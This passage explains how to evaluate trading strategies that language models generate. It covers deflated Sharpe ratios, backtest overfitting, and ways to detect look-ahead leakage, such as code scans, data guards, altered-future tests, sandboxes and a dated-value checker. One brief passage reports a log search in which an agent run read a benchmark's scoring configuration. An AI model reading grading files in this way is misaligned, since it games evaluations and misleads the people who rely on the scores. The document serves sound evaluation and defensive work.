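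$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - a\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right).$$

In this formula $SR$ and $SR_0$ are daily figures and $T$ is the number of days. The skewness $a$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $k$ is above 3 when extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution. Both make the denominator larger for a profitable strategy, which lowers the result when the strategy is above its threshold. For normal returns and ordinary Sharpe ratios the denominator is almost exactly 1, and the formula reduces to

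$$DSR \approx \Phi\big((SR - SR_0)\sqrt{\text{years}}\big)$$

with annual Sharpe ratios. A value of 0.5 means that the strategy did exactly as well as the luckiest of $N$ trials would do on average. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.95.

The formula's threshold accounts for the gain from choosing among different trials, and dividing by the error accounts for the luck that all the trials share.

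### What the correction did to Gencay's searches

Gencay applied this test to the search of 102 recorded trials described earlier. GPT-4.1 was prompted with a rotating list of 20 economic ideas and built a hundred strategies for large US shares from a restricted set of tools. The best one bought shares that looked oversold and sold those that looked overbought, with an adjustment for unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio over the five-year design window was 1.69.

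The luck threshold was 1.21, which implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The rest of the calculation needs only the published figures:

$$(1.69 - 1.21)\times\sqrt{5} \approx 1.07, \qquad \Phi(1.07) \approx 0.86.$$

That agrees with the published value of 0.86, which is short of 0.95. In the four-year test window, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14. It earned 4.7% in total, while an equal investment in all the shares earned 40.8%.

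The result depends heavily on an accurate count of the strategies tried. If this had been the only one, the threshold would have been zero and the value above 0.999. If the record had listed 20 trials with the same spread, the threshold would have been 0.91 and the value would have passed at 0.96. A developer who forgets an afternoon of early experiments could easily leave out enough trials to make that difference.

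Gencay then repeated the search five times with 18 trials each. All five runs settled on the same kind of strategy, which buys when a price moves sharply out of a quiet range. All five winners made money in the test window, with Sharpe ratios from 0.59 to 0.70. But their deflated values were only 0.15 to 0.29. All were below 0.5, which means that each winner's score in the design window was below the luck threshold for its search.

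The agreement between the five searches is weak confirmation. The same model searched the same prices each time, and three of the five winners were nearly identical, so this was closer to one result than to five. The strategies also earned less in the test, at 26% to 33%, than the equal investment in the market, which had a similar Sharpe ratio.

Claude Sonnet 5 searched more widely than GPT-4.1 in the hundred-candidate procedure. Only 80 of its 100 proposals were valid, but they used 39 different combinations of inputs, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design window, with a deflated value of 0.18. In the test window, that strategy had a Sharpe ratio of −0.33 and lost 29%.

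Gençay's follow-up paper covers 53 searches, most with about a hundred trials. The 16 ordinary searches always returned a winner. The other 37 had to compare their winner with a luck threshold that they updated after every trial, and 36 of them returned nothing that passed. The one winner that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the test window, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

The rejected strategies may still have had value. Distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero at the usual significance level takes about eleven years of data, and the test windows for US shares lasted four years. The follow-up also included no planted strategy with a real advantage, so nobody knows how often the threshold would reject a good one.

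### What counts as a trial

Trials that closely resemble each other distort the calculation. In the ordinary GPT-4.1 searches on US shares, 62% of the candidates in a typical run had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier candidate. By one measure, a hundred trials amounted to six to eight independent series of returns. Counting all hundred therefore sets $K(N)$ too high, and Gençay estimates that this raises the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

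Near-copies also shrink the measured spread, which can lower the threshold. Suppose 30 trials have a spread of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 1.04. A developer then reruns an average program 30 more times with trivial changes. $K(N)$ rises from 2.07 to 2.35, but the spread falls to 0.35, so the threshold drops to 0.82. A best score of 0.9 now exceeds the threshold, even though the best strategy has not changed.

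Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-copies into twelve recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never go down eliminated it.

Non-deterministic code routinely produces near-copies like these. A developer who runs each program five times and enters every run as a separate trial will reduce the spread in the same way. Averaging the five runs and entering one trial per program is safer. The reruns then need no correction, because nobody has chosen among them.

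Another option is to ignore the measured spread and use the theoretical error of a Sharpe ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study that tests decision models against the market, does this because most of its 545 recorded trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. With only 139 test days, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.2 annualized. Near-copies of a strategy cannot lower this threshold, but the method treats every trial as an independent strategy, so hardly any real strategy could pass on so little data.

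### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio is used to evaluate a single selected strategy. To evaluate the selection process itself, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often the strategy that performs best on one part of the data ranks in the worse half of the candidates on the rest.

To estimate this, they divide the period into an even number of blocks and try every way of using half the blocks to choose a program and the other half to check it. Here is a small example with four programs and four blocks, where performance is the total return in percent.

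| Program | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −4 | −5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −4 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks. A wins on blocks 1 and 2 with 11% but comes last on blocks 3 and 4 with −9%. Choosing on blocks 3 and 4 picks C, which comes last on the other two. The remaining four choices all pick B, which also comes first on the other two blocks every time. The winner fell into the worse half of the ranking on the other blocks in two of the six cases, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 33%. Gencay uses 16 blocks, which can be split in 12,870 ways, and ranks the candidates by Sharpe ratio.

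The method requires the returns of every trial, including the bad ones. Deleting the bad trials raises the median of the ranking and changes the figure.

In one of Gencay's experiments, the probability of overfitting was a useful warning. It was 0.80 for a search over 39 exchange-traded funds, calculated from the design window alone, and the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 in that window to −0.23 in the test window. But in the 102-trial search the probability was only 0.01, and the winner still collapsed in the test window. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could stay ahead of them even after losing almost all of its own advantage. Because the method measures rank, it doesn't detect a fall that affects all the strategies.

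Bailey and colleagues propose it to replace the usual test window, which they criticise for ignoring the number of trials. That criticism goes too far if nobody has looked at the window before, because a single test of a strategy chosen beforehand gives an unbiased score, however many others were tried first. Their stronger objections are that researchers usually know how prices moved in the test period and that a short window gives a very uncertain result.

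One of Zhang's searches shows why the window has to be untouched. In its thirteenth run, a language model proposed a rule that sold insurance against falls in a Nasdaq-100 fund, using options that expired the same day. The system tested candidates in one period, tested the survivors in a second, and held back a third. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first period, 3.34 in the second and 0.26 in the third. The second period was separate from the first, but the rule had to do well there to be considered at all. Both later periods lasted only about six months, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio an error of about 1.4, so neither 3.34 nor 0.26 is a precise estimate of the rule's worth.

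### Why neither correction removes a leak

Both methods assume that each trial's returns are valid and test whether luck could explain the best trial's returns. A leak produces returns that luck can't explain, so both methods attribute those returns to skill.

Gencay's planted strategy, which used the next day's return, is the extreme case. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated value of 1.00, which no realistic number of trials could have lowered. Assuming normal returns and the spread of 0.48 from the 102-trial search, it would take more than $10^{1000}$ trials to bring the deflated value below 0.95.

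Gencay left the planted strategy out of the trial record so that it would not distort the other results, but including it would not have exposed the leak. One score of 34.7 among 99 ordinary ones would raise the measured spread to about 3.5 and the threshold to about 9. The planted strategy would still pass easily, and the threshold would be unreasonably high for strategies without a leak.

The probability of backtest overfitting can fall, and so look better, when a leak enters the search. If the table of four programs gained a fifth that used future prices and earned 10% in every block, that program would rank first in every choosing half and every checking half, and the probability would drop from 33% to zero.

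A search also makes leaks more likely to reach the reader, because it looks for high scores and leaks produce them. Suppose 2% of candidate programs leak and any leaky program beats every clean one. The winner of a search then leaks whenever the search contains at least one leak. For 100 independent candidates the probability is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

It is 2% with one candidate and 18% with ten. The person running the search sees only that the larger search found a better strategy.

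Most leaks are too weak to make a program win every time. If the clean programs' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a leak adds 1.0, the best-scoring of 100 programs has a leak about 46% of the time. If the leak adds 0.5, the gain from knowing the market's direction with certainty on ten days a year, the winner has a leak about 15% of the time. That is still more than seven times the rate among all the candidates, and the winner's score would look ordinary.

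In Zhang's records, the system tested 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, and only one passed. That hypothesis used trading volume from the same period whose outcome it was supposed to predict.

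## Code scans and guarded data access

Statistical corrections don't remove leaks, so a harness has to find them in the code or block them when the program reads the data. SysTradeBench tries to do both with three checks. A scan looks for suspicious expressions in the code, a wrapper around the price data raises an error when the program tries to read a later bar, and a timestamp rule covers strategies that use one-minute bars. The scan and the timestamp rule only log warnings, so a strategy fails the anti-leak gate only when the wrapper raises an error.

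The prompt also includes an instruction for the models to use only past and present data. Gencay calls this kind of instruction a weak guardrail, because a program can still read later prices if the harness leaves them accessible.

### Scanning the syntax tree

Before Python runs a program, it parses it into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of each expression fit together. In the tree, `close.shift(-1)` is a call to `shift` whose argument is a minus sign applied to 1. A scan of the tree finds this call whatever the spacing or line breaks, and it ignores comments because the tree leaves them out.

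Cao and colleagues' scan searches for negative shifts, forward indexing such as `arr[i+k]` inside a loop, slices that reverse the rest of a table, and the words "future", "forward", "peek" and "next". The table shows these patterns applied to some short examples. As before, `up` marks days that closed higher than the previous day, and multiplying it by a return gives the strategy's gain.

| Code | Uses later prices too early? | Matches the scan's patterns? |
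|---|---|---|
| `up = close.shift(-1) > close` | yes | yes |
| `gain = up * close.pct_change()` | yes | no |
| `gain = up * close.pct_change().shift(-1)` | no | yes |
| `z = (close - close.mean()) / close.std()` | yes | no |
| `close = close.bfill()` | yes, if there is a gap | no |
| `later = close.values[1:]`, then `later[i]` | yes | no |

A minus sign doesn't reliably indicate look-ahead leakage. The scan would pass the `gain` line without one, even though that line has the missing lag that earned 8.1% on the six prices. It would flag the other `gain` line, which correctly pairs each signal with the next day's return and loses the same 1.9% as the properly lagged program.

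The scan also fails to flag scaling by the whole-sample mean, because nothing in the expression refers to a later row. Adding `mean()` to the list would not help much, since the same call is safe on a table that holds only past prices. More generally, Fonseca points out that a recipe for avoiding leaks protects only against the kind of leak it was written for.

The last row of the table shows aliasing, in which code reaches the same data under a second name. The array `later` starts at the second price, so `later[i]` is `close[i+1]`, though it looks like a lookup of the current bar. Similarly, a program can set `k = -1` and call `close.shift(k)`, which a scan can catch only by tracing where `k` got its value.

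*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on quantitative research, includes a check that does some of this tracing. It covered 3,897 candidate programs, which were allowed to use only information known at the market's open. The check first flagged all 627 programs that appeared to use the current day's index to read a price or other figure not yet known at the open. It then followed the index back through the chain of function calls. In 417 of the flagged programs, the index referred to the previous trading day, which is safe. The other 210, all from a system labelled C1-muse, used the current day's closing price to determine whether a share could be traded.

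Without the tracing, two thirds of the flags would have been false alarms. Even with it, the check can't follow aliases, so *Report2Alpha-Bench* treats a clean result as necessary but not sufficient for ruling out look-ahead leakage.

### False alarms

Cao and colleagues have the scan warn about code instead of rejecting it because they expect many false positives, such as `df.shift(-1)` in post-processing. Forward indexing is also harmless in a loop that uses `position[i+1] = signal[i]`, a normal way to apply a one-day lag, because it writes to the next bar without reading it. The syntax tree marks whether an expression reads or writes, so a careful scan can distinguish this assignment from a read of future data.

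The word list is harder to defend. If the scan matches parts of names, it will flag any variable called `futures`, even though one of SysTradeBench's own strategies trades futures contracts. It will also flag `forward_fill`, the safe way to fill a gap in the data. The clean example program in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) would trigger it twice, for a legitimate line that builds training labels with `forward_labels` and for `next_bar`, which delays each order fill until the next bar.

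The benchmark also flags rolling averages that omit `min_periods`, an optional setting for the minimum number of values a window needs before pandas returns a result.

```python
df['close'].rolling(20, min_periods=20).mean()   # "safe" in SysTradeBench
df['close'].rolling(20).mean()                   # flagged
```

The flagged line doesn't compute an average from fewer than 20 bars, though Cao and colleagues say it may. According to pandas' *Windowing operations* guide, `min_periods` defaults to the full window when the window is a fixed number of rows, so both lines leave the first 19 rows empty and give identical results after that.

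The warning would be accurate for a window defined by time, such as `rolling("20D")`, where `min_periods` defaults to 1. On the six prices, assuming one row per calendar day, `rolling("3D").mean()` gives 100 on the first day and 101 on the second, while `rolling(3).mean()` gives no value until the third. Even the short windows contain only current and past prices, so they don't cause look-ahead, but they can make a strategy trade before it has enough history.

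Meanwhile, a real leak can satisfy the rule:

```python
df['close'].rolling(20, min_periods=20, center=True).mean()
```

This window includes the nine bars after the current one. The pandas guide also describes `FixedForwardWindowIndexer`, which creates forward-looking rolling windows. The word scan would probably catch that name, but its patterns do not include `center=True`.

These alarms affect the ranking of models even though they don't fail a program. SysTradeBench gives each valid program a leakage subscore that starts at 10 and makes up 30% of its reliability score. It deducts two points for each negative shift and one for a missing `min_periods`. The correct `gain` line above would therefore lower the reliability score by 0.6 and the harmless rolling average by 0.3, while scaling by the whole-sample mean wouldn't change it.

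A stricter scan could reject any code it cannot prove safe, but it would also reject many clean programs. Fonseca's checker takes this approach and rejected 15 of 20 clean cases in a deliberately difficult test set.

### A guard around the data

SysTradeBench's second layer works while the program runs. The harness wraps the market data in a `LeakageGuard` object, and any forbidden read raises a `LeakageError`, which fails the gate immediately. A similar minimal guard for a list of prices needs only a few lines of code.

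```python
class Guard:
    def __init__(self, prices):
        self.prices, self.today = prices, 0
    def __getitem__(self, day):
        if day > self.today:
            raise LeakageError(day)
        return self.prices[day]
```

The harness creates `data = Guard(prices)` and increases `data.today` by one as each bar closes. Python runs `__getitem__` whenever the program looks up a value, as in `data[3]`. On the second of the six days, `data.today` is 1 because the count starts at 0, so `data[2]` raises an error instead of returning the next day's 101. The guard catches disguised lookups that a scan misses because it raises the error however the program arrived at the number 2. In MintEval, the same kind of error exposed the programs that read the unfinished hour.

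This guard still has a serious flaw. `data[-1]` passes the test because −1 is less than 1, and Python then returns the last price in the list, 106. In a live trading program, `[-1]` normally means "the latest price", so a model trained on a lot of live trading code may well write it. The guard must reject negative numbers or count them back from the current day.

A bigger difficulty is that most model-written strategies work on whole columns. The benchmark's example of safe code uses `df['close']` to get the entire closing-price column, then computes a rolling average for every day at once. If the guard allows access to the full column, the program can also compute the column's mean, which includes future prices. The guard receives the same request in both cases, because the leak happens afterwards, inside pandas.

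SysTradeBench's harness passes the market data to the program's `run()` function in a single call, and the program steps through the bars itself. This adds to the problem because a guard needs some way to determine which bar the program is processing.

A safer design calls the strategy once per bar and passes it only the prices so far. Then `prices[-1]` is today's price and `prices.mean()` is the mean of the prices so far, so code that would leak on a full table becomes correct without any change. The harness should pass a copy, because a NumPy slice is a view, and its `base` attribute gives access to the full array, including later prices.

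The drawback is speed. With a million one-minute bars, as in SysTradeBench's cryptocurrency files, a program that recalculated the mean of all past prices at every bar would read about 500 billion values, because the average bar has half a million before it. Keeping a running total avoids most of this work, but requires the model to write a less familiar kind of program.

A guard also acts only on code that runs. SysTradeBench ran 235 short tests on programs that had already passed its gates, and 18 of them crashed, some because a trend-following strategy looked up an entry price that it had never stored. The gates had evidently not run every part of those programs. For example, a forbidden read that happens only after a stop-loss goes undetected if no stop-loss occurs during the check.

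### Timestamps and trade logs

For strategies on one-minute bars, SysTradeBench also requires every feature to use only rows timestamped no later than the current bar. Cao and colleagues give the example of a rolling mean at 10:30 that used bars up to 10:35. A centred window causes this kind of error, and the rule catches it if the harness records which rows went into each feature.

The rule assumes that a timestamp shows when a figure became known. Two of the benchmark's strategies, Dual Thrust and R-Breaker, trade minute by minute around price levels taken from earlier trading. Suppose a program builds daily bars for them and labels each bar with the start of the day, as pandas does by default. If the price peaks at 106 at 15:00, the bar stamped 00:00 includes that peak. A program that reads this bar at 10:30 passes the rule, since 00:00 is earlier than 10:30. To catch this leak, the check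 would have to use the time each bar was complete.

Five of the twelve strategies use only daily bars, so the timestamp rule never applies to them.

A check outside the three layers can catch the missing lag. Each program has to write a trade log and an audit log of its signal on every bar. The harness picks ten trades at random and tests whether the signal on the entry bar matches the trade.

In the six-price example, the program without the lag profits from the rise on day 2, so it must have bought at 100 at the close of day 1. If the trade log records that purchase on day 1, the check fails because the audit log has no signal for that day. If the trade log gives day 2 as the entry date, the entry price of 100 doesn't match that day's close of 102, and the benchmark requires entry prices to match the market data.

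This check misses `shift(-1)`, because a program that computes its signal from tomorrow's price will log that signal on the day of the purchase, and the two logs will match. It can also miss an occasional fault, because it covers only ten trades. If 5% of a long list of trades have the wrong entry, the chance that the ten include at least one of them is about 40%.

### What the sandbox blocks

The sandbox limits what a program can reach outside the data it receives. A program without a network connection cannot download prices from after the test period, look up a company's later earnings or query a language model about later events. A restricted file system stops it from reading the harness's reference answers, provided they are stored outside the files it can access. These limits also make runs easier to repeat, since changes to a web page cannot affect the result.

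Cao and colleagues describe import hooks that stop a program from loading Python's `socket`, `urllib` and `requests` modules. But the file-reading functions in pandas also accept web addresses, so the operating system should cut the program's network connection as well.

The sandbox has to supply the prices for the whole backtest, so it cannot block the later ones. SysTradeBench gives each program read access to the market data in `/data/`. A program could therefore call `pd.read_csv()` and load an ordinary table that includes every later row, with no guard to restrict access. Many analysis scripts start this way, so the leak could be accidental. The code scan has no pattern to detect it. Keeping the price files outside the sandbox and passing in only the rows the program may use would prevent this.

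When agents need wider access, a harness can search its records afterwards. *Report2Alpha-Bench* searched every command and its output from 28 runs for test-period dates and the scoring configuration. A review of all 107 mentions found one read of the scoring configuration and no command that read market data from the test period. This kind of search can miss a command that loads a whole file without mentioning a date or printing anything, so it is weaker than keeping the test data off the machine.

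None of these restrictions affects what the model learned in training, or corrections that the data provider has already made to the stored prices.

### Giving the program less to read

At each step, the R backtesting package ledgr gives the strategy only the current bars, the current values of features the user has registered, and the strategy's own positions and cash. The strategy therefore has no full table in which to look up tomorrow's price. According to the documentation, this does not clean data that were already contaminated. If a user loads a table with a column scaled by the whole-sample mean, the strategy will receive today's value of that column, which depends on later prices.

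Gencay's system goes further by not letting the model write code. The model builds a strategy by choosing from a register of features and operations, such as momentum over 252 days, comparisons and rolling statistics. It can delay a value, but the system rejects a negative lag and returns an error so that the model can correct its request. The engine then applies a one-day lag to every strategy, so the model cannot omit it. To test a leaky strategy, Gencay had to insert one by hand.

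The menu can express fairly complicated strategies. Gencay used 84 connected operations to rebuild a human trader's rule system, and the rebuilt version's entry and exit conditions all matched the original program's on every bar. With the menu, 99 of GPT-4.1's 100 proposals were valid. An earlier version had the model write its strategy as structured text with no checks along the way, and the system rejected all 60 strategies for invalid features or parameters.

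The protection depends on the register being correct. If a programmer accidentally centred one of the registered rolling averages, every strategy that used it would leak. But reviewing a few dozen features once is far easier than reviewing every new program. The drawback is that the model can't use an idea until somebody has added the necessary parts. The approach therefore doesn't suit SysTradeBench, which tests how well models write code.

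### The results for 17 models

Cao and colleagues asked 17 models to write programs for 12 strategies, which makes 204 possible submissions. They report that 78.4% parsed and 61.8% passed every gate. The results for each model add up to slightly different totals, shown below.

| Gate | Submissions that passed, of 204 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 172 | 84.3% |
| Required fields | 163 | 79.9% |
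| Execution without errors | 153 | 75.0% |
| Determinism | 152 | 74.5% |
| Anti-leak | 160 | 78.4% |
| Audit logs | 144 | 70.6% |

By this count, 84.3% of the submissions parsed. The paper's list of strategies gives yet another total for programs that passed every gate, 138 of 204, or 67.6%. The differences are too small to change the overall finding that most failures were unrelated to leakage or randomness. The four best models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, o3 and Grok-4 Fast) passed the anti-leak gate on all 12 strategies.

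More programs passed the anti-leak gate than ran without errors. No model's anti-leak rate is below its execution rate. It is higher by one program each for GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-3 Pro, and by two each for Grok-3 and Grok-Code Fast. At least seven programs therefore passed the anti-leak gate without running successfully, perhaps because they crashed before they could read a forbidden price. (Only Gemini-2.5 Pro has a determinism rate below its execution rate, again by one program.)

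The totals limit how many leaks the anti-leak gate can have caught. If every program that lacked a required field also failed the later gates, 163 programs reached the anti-leak gate and it rejected three (about 2%), one from Claude Opus 4.5 and two from Gemini-2.5 Pro. For both models, the number of rejections equals the number of programs that had the required fields but did not run.

This match has two possible explanations. The guard may have stopped all three programs with a `LeakageError`, which would also count as a failure to run. Or the programs may have crashed for reasons unrelated to leakage, and the harness marked them as failing both gates. The published counts don't distinguish these cases, so the guard could have caught anywhere from zero to three leaks. The number it missed is unknown, because a program that takes a whole-sample mean may run without errors and pass.

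The results also don't show how much a leak changes a backtest's return. Cao and colleagues assert that leakage and non-determinism inflate backtests, but they never compare a faulty program's return with that of a repaired version. Their preliminary return tests, which used ten-bar samples and no trading costs, were too limited to show the effect.

They estimate that the 1,020 full-year backtests they postponed would take about 450 hours of processor time, an average of about 26 minutes each. The benchmark's sandbox stops a program after ten minutes, so many of these backtests would not finish.

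## Testing with altered future data, and ruling look-ahead out

Code scans and data guards are meant to detect forbidden reads. A harness can also test whether later data affect a program's decisions, as ALPHAQT-BENCH does with shortened price histories. The harness runs the strategy, changes or deletes everything that became known after some time *t*, runs the strategy again, and compares the two decisions at *t*. If they differ and nothing else changed, the program used future data. Aliases can't hide a leak from this test because the test doesn't depend on how the code is written.

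### The test on a whole-sample mean

The earlier rule buys for the next day whenever the close is below the whole-sample mean, which is 102.7 for the six prices (100, 102, 101, 104, 103 and 106). The table shows the rule's decision at each close, on the original prices and then on three versions in which only the prices after that day are changed.

| Day | Original prices | Later prices 10% higher | Later prices 10% lower | Later prices deleted |
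|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy | buy | cash | cash |
| 2 | buy | buy | cash | cash |
| 3 | buy | buy | cash | cash |
| 4 | cash | buy | cash | cash |
| 5 | cash | buy | cash | cash |

A rule without look-ahead would make the same decision across each row. This rule's decision changes in 8 of the 15 altered runs. On day 2, lowering the later prices reduces the mean to 95.8, so the close of 102 is no longer below it and the rule no longer buys. Raising them increases the mean to 109.6 and the rule still buys, so a harness that tried only higher prices on that day would miss the leak. Trying both higher and lower prices exposes the leak on all five days.

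The misses happen because the mean can change without changing the buy-or-cash decision. Comparing the means would reveal the leak in all 15 runs, but it can also cause false alarms, because programs sometimes have a good reason to compute later values. For example, the line `gain = up * close.pct_change().shift(-1)` only calculates the strategy's result, and no decision depends on it, but a code scan would wrongly flag it.

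To catch a missing lag, the harness has to compare positions instead of signals and treat each day's position as a decision made at the previous day's close. Suppose it changes day 2's close from 102 to 99. For the rule that buys after a rise, the program with the lag is in cash on day 2 in both runs. The program without the lag holds the share in the original run and cash in the altered run, so the test catches it.

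### Choosing where to cut

One altered run checks every decision up to the cut. The whole-sample mean depends on all later prices, so a single cut can expose the leak on many earlier days. A program that uses `shift(-1)` reads only one day ahead, so only the decision on the cut day can change. If the program reads ahead every day, any cut can catch the leak, but a cut is much less likely to catch a leak that occurs on only a few days.

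Reading one day ahead on ten days a year can add about 0.5 to the Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill. Over five years of daily data, that makes 50 leaking decisions out of 1,260. Five randomly placed cuts have an 18% chance of hitting at least one of them, and it takes 74 cuts to reach 95%. At one second per run, testing all 1,260 days takes a practical 21 minutes, but testing each of a million one-minute bars would take more than 11 days.

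An experiment in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* shows how much the cut days matter. The harness for its benchmark, rta-bench-1, replaces every price and headline after a cut day with a random one. Everything the agent saw up to the cut must stay the same to the last byte. The harness replays the model's recorded replies, so the model can't cause a difference between runs.

The agents decide at every fifth close. If the harness wrongly shows them that evening's headlines, the leak lasts only one evening, so the check can detect it only when the cut falls on a decision day. The benchmark's standard cuts, at fixed fractions of each period, missed every planted one-day leak in the 2026 runs, while cuts on decision days caught all 48 planted leaks.

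### Cutting the data after each trade

Truncation, which deletes the later data, is the simplest version to build because it doesn't require inventing alternative prices. The trading bot Freqtrade does this with its `lookahead-analysis` command. The command runs a normal backtest as a baseline, then runs two more for each trade from the same starting date, one on data that end shortly after the entry and one on data that end shortly after the exit. It reports bias if the entry or exit disappears, or if any indicator has a different value on that date. A strategy with 100 trades can therefore need 201 backtests, although the user can limit how many trades the command checks.

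The shortened runs load only the asset that the strategy traded. With normal settings, other assets might use up the cash in the full run but not in the short one, so a trade could appear or vanish even without look-ahead. Freqtrade avoids these false alarms by setting the simulated account to a billion and each purchase to 10,000, and by allowing at least as many open trades as there are assets.

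The command tests only trades that the full run made. Its documentation warns that a strategy can pass because some of its signals never occurred. A leak can also prevent a trade:

```python
falls = close.shift(-5) < close   # will the price be lower in five bars?
buy = up & ~falls                 # buy after a rise, unless it will
```

The full run contains none of the purchases that this code prevented, so no shortened run checks them. The remaining purchases pass because, when the data end before the fifth bar, pandas compares a missing value with a price and returns false, so the program still buys. The test therefore misses a leak that removes losing trades. Comparing indicator values might catch it, but only if the program stores `falls` as an indicator.

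A one-bar leak may go undetected for a different reason. In one published version of Freqtrade's source code, the shortened data continue for one bar after the entry, because the engine never buys on the last bar. A signal that uses `shift(-1)` can still use the next price, so the entry still occurs. Whether the indicator comparison catches the leak depends on exactly where the data end. A reliable test for one-bar leaks must cut the data at the bar that produced the signal and compare the signals without waiting for a fill.

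### Shifting the window

*DataFlow* (Saggese and Smith, 2025) describes another version of the test, as part of a framework for running machine-learning models on continuous streams of data. The test divides the data into windows, or tiles, in several ways. The result at a given time must be the same in every window that contains enough history (three days for a three-day average, for example).

In the six-price example, the trailing three-day average on day 4 is 102.3 whether it is calculated from prices for days 2 to 4 or days 1 to 6. A centred average needs the day 5 price, so it gives 102.7 with the longer range and no value with the shorter one, which shows that it uses future data.

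The test misses look-ahead if every window contains the later price that the program needs. For example, the centred average for day 3 is 102.3 whether the window covers days 1 to 5 or days 2 to 6, because both include day 4. At least one window therefore has to end on the day being tested.

Moving the start of the window can cause false alarms. The mean of all prices so far is a legitimate input, but on day 4 it is 101.75 if the data start on day 1 and 102.3 if they start on day 2. Exponential averages also depend on the start date because they give some weight to every earlier price. Freqtrade starts all its look-ahead runs on the same date to avoid this problem. It has a separate command, `recursive-analysis`, for finding indicators that depend on the amount of earlier history. According to Freqtrade's documentation, this command also includes a simple look-ahead check, but only on indicator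 values.

### Why random code spoils the comparison

All these tests assume that only the data changed between runs. Suppose a program without a leak acts on each signal with probability one half and doesn't fix its seed. Two runs will disagree on about half the signals, and over ten signals the chance of at least one disagreement is 99.9%. The test will report look-ahead where there is none. Allowing a few mismatches to avoid this will also let weak leaks pass.

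Fixing the seed does not always solve this:

```python
a = np.random.rand(len(close))   # random numbers for share A
b = np.random.rand(len(close))   # random numbers for share B
```

With six days of data, share B's first random number is the seventh in the sequence. If the data is cut to four days, it is the fifth, so the decisions for share B may change even though the program never looked ahead. Altering the later prices instead of deleting them avoids this problem because the number of rows stays the same.

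The harness should first run the saved program twice on unchanged data. If the two runs differ, the non-determinism has to be fixed before testing for look-ahead. The harness must not have the model rewrite the program between runs, because it would then be comparing two programs.

### From one test to every possible future

An altered-future test covers only the dates and alterations that someone tried. Fonseca's definition of look-ahead-free code requires the decision at every time *t* to stay the same under every possible change to later data.

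The idea comes from computer security, where it is called non-interference. A program keeps a password secret if changing the password never changes anything an outsider can see. In Fonseca's version, future data takes the place of the password, and the trading decision is what the outsider sees.

The requirement depends on a figure's availability time, not its reference time. In the earlier example, a database filed first-quarter earnings under 31 March, although the company published them on 25 April. To test a decision made on 10 April, a harness might alter everything dated after 10 April. The earnings figure would then be the same in both runs, and a program that used it two weeks early would pass. A harness that selects data by availability time alters the earnings too and finds the leak.

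A program can use data about the future without look-ahead if that data has already been published. Flox's *lookahead detector*, the guide to a code scan for trading programs, gives the example of `next_funding_time`, the time of the next payment between holders of certain crypto contracts. The exchange announces this time in advance.

### Why no checker can be right about every program

No checker can read every possible program and determine whether it meets Fonseca's requirement. Fonseca shows this using the halting problem, the classic result that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

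The proof builds a trading pipeline around some other program. Each day the pipeline simulates one more step of that program. It then labels tomorrow's price with an availability time:

```python
available = t if has_stopped(program, steps=t) else t + 1
```

The pipeline uses the next day's price in its decision on day *t* if the simulated program has stopped by then, and otherwise does not. It therefore leaks if and only if the simulated program eventually stops. A checker that gave the right answer for every pipeline would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

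Testing with altered future data can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. Someone who keeps trying more dates and alterations will eventually find a leak if there is one, but no number of clean tests proves that the next one will also be clean.

Fonseca attributes the difficulty to availability times that depend on data values, as in the line above. That seems too narrow, because an ordinary condition has the same effect:

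```python
x = tomorrow if has_stopped(program, steps=t) else 0
```

Here tomorrow's price keeps its correct availability time, yet deciding whether the program leaks is just as hard. Banning value-dependent times doesn't make a perfect check possible, but it does allow a quick check that never accepts a program that leaks, provided the check may reject some programs that don't.

### A language with dated values

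Fonseca designed a small language for such a check. Every value has an availability time, which may come from the current time, a fixed date or the availability of other data. A program can add a fixed delay to these times or take the earliest or latest of several, but an availability time can't depend on a price or any other value.

The checker goes through the pipeline once. At each step it works out a bound, the latest time at which any of the data behind the result became available.

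| Step in the pipeline | Bound on the result |
|---|---|
| Read a price or other source value | The value's availability time |
| Calculate something from several values | The latest of their bounds |
| Give a value a new timestamp | Unchanged |
| Read stored data as they stood at time *A* | *A* |
| Make a decision at time *t* | Accepted only if the bound is no later than *t* |

The whole-sample mean uses six closing prices, and the last one becomes available on day 6, so the mean's bound is day 6. A decision on day 2 can't use it, whatever the prices are. The trailing average of days 2, 3 and 4 has a bound of day 4, so a decision at the close on day 4 may use it.

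The rule about timestamps stops a program from using tomorrow's price by labeling it with today's date. A checker that relied on labels would accept that price, but Fonseca's checker keeps the original bound and rejects it. A program can still read stored data as they stood at time *A*, because the database then returns only versions that existed at *A*. This lets the program use the earnings figures available at *A*, even if the company later corrected them.

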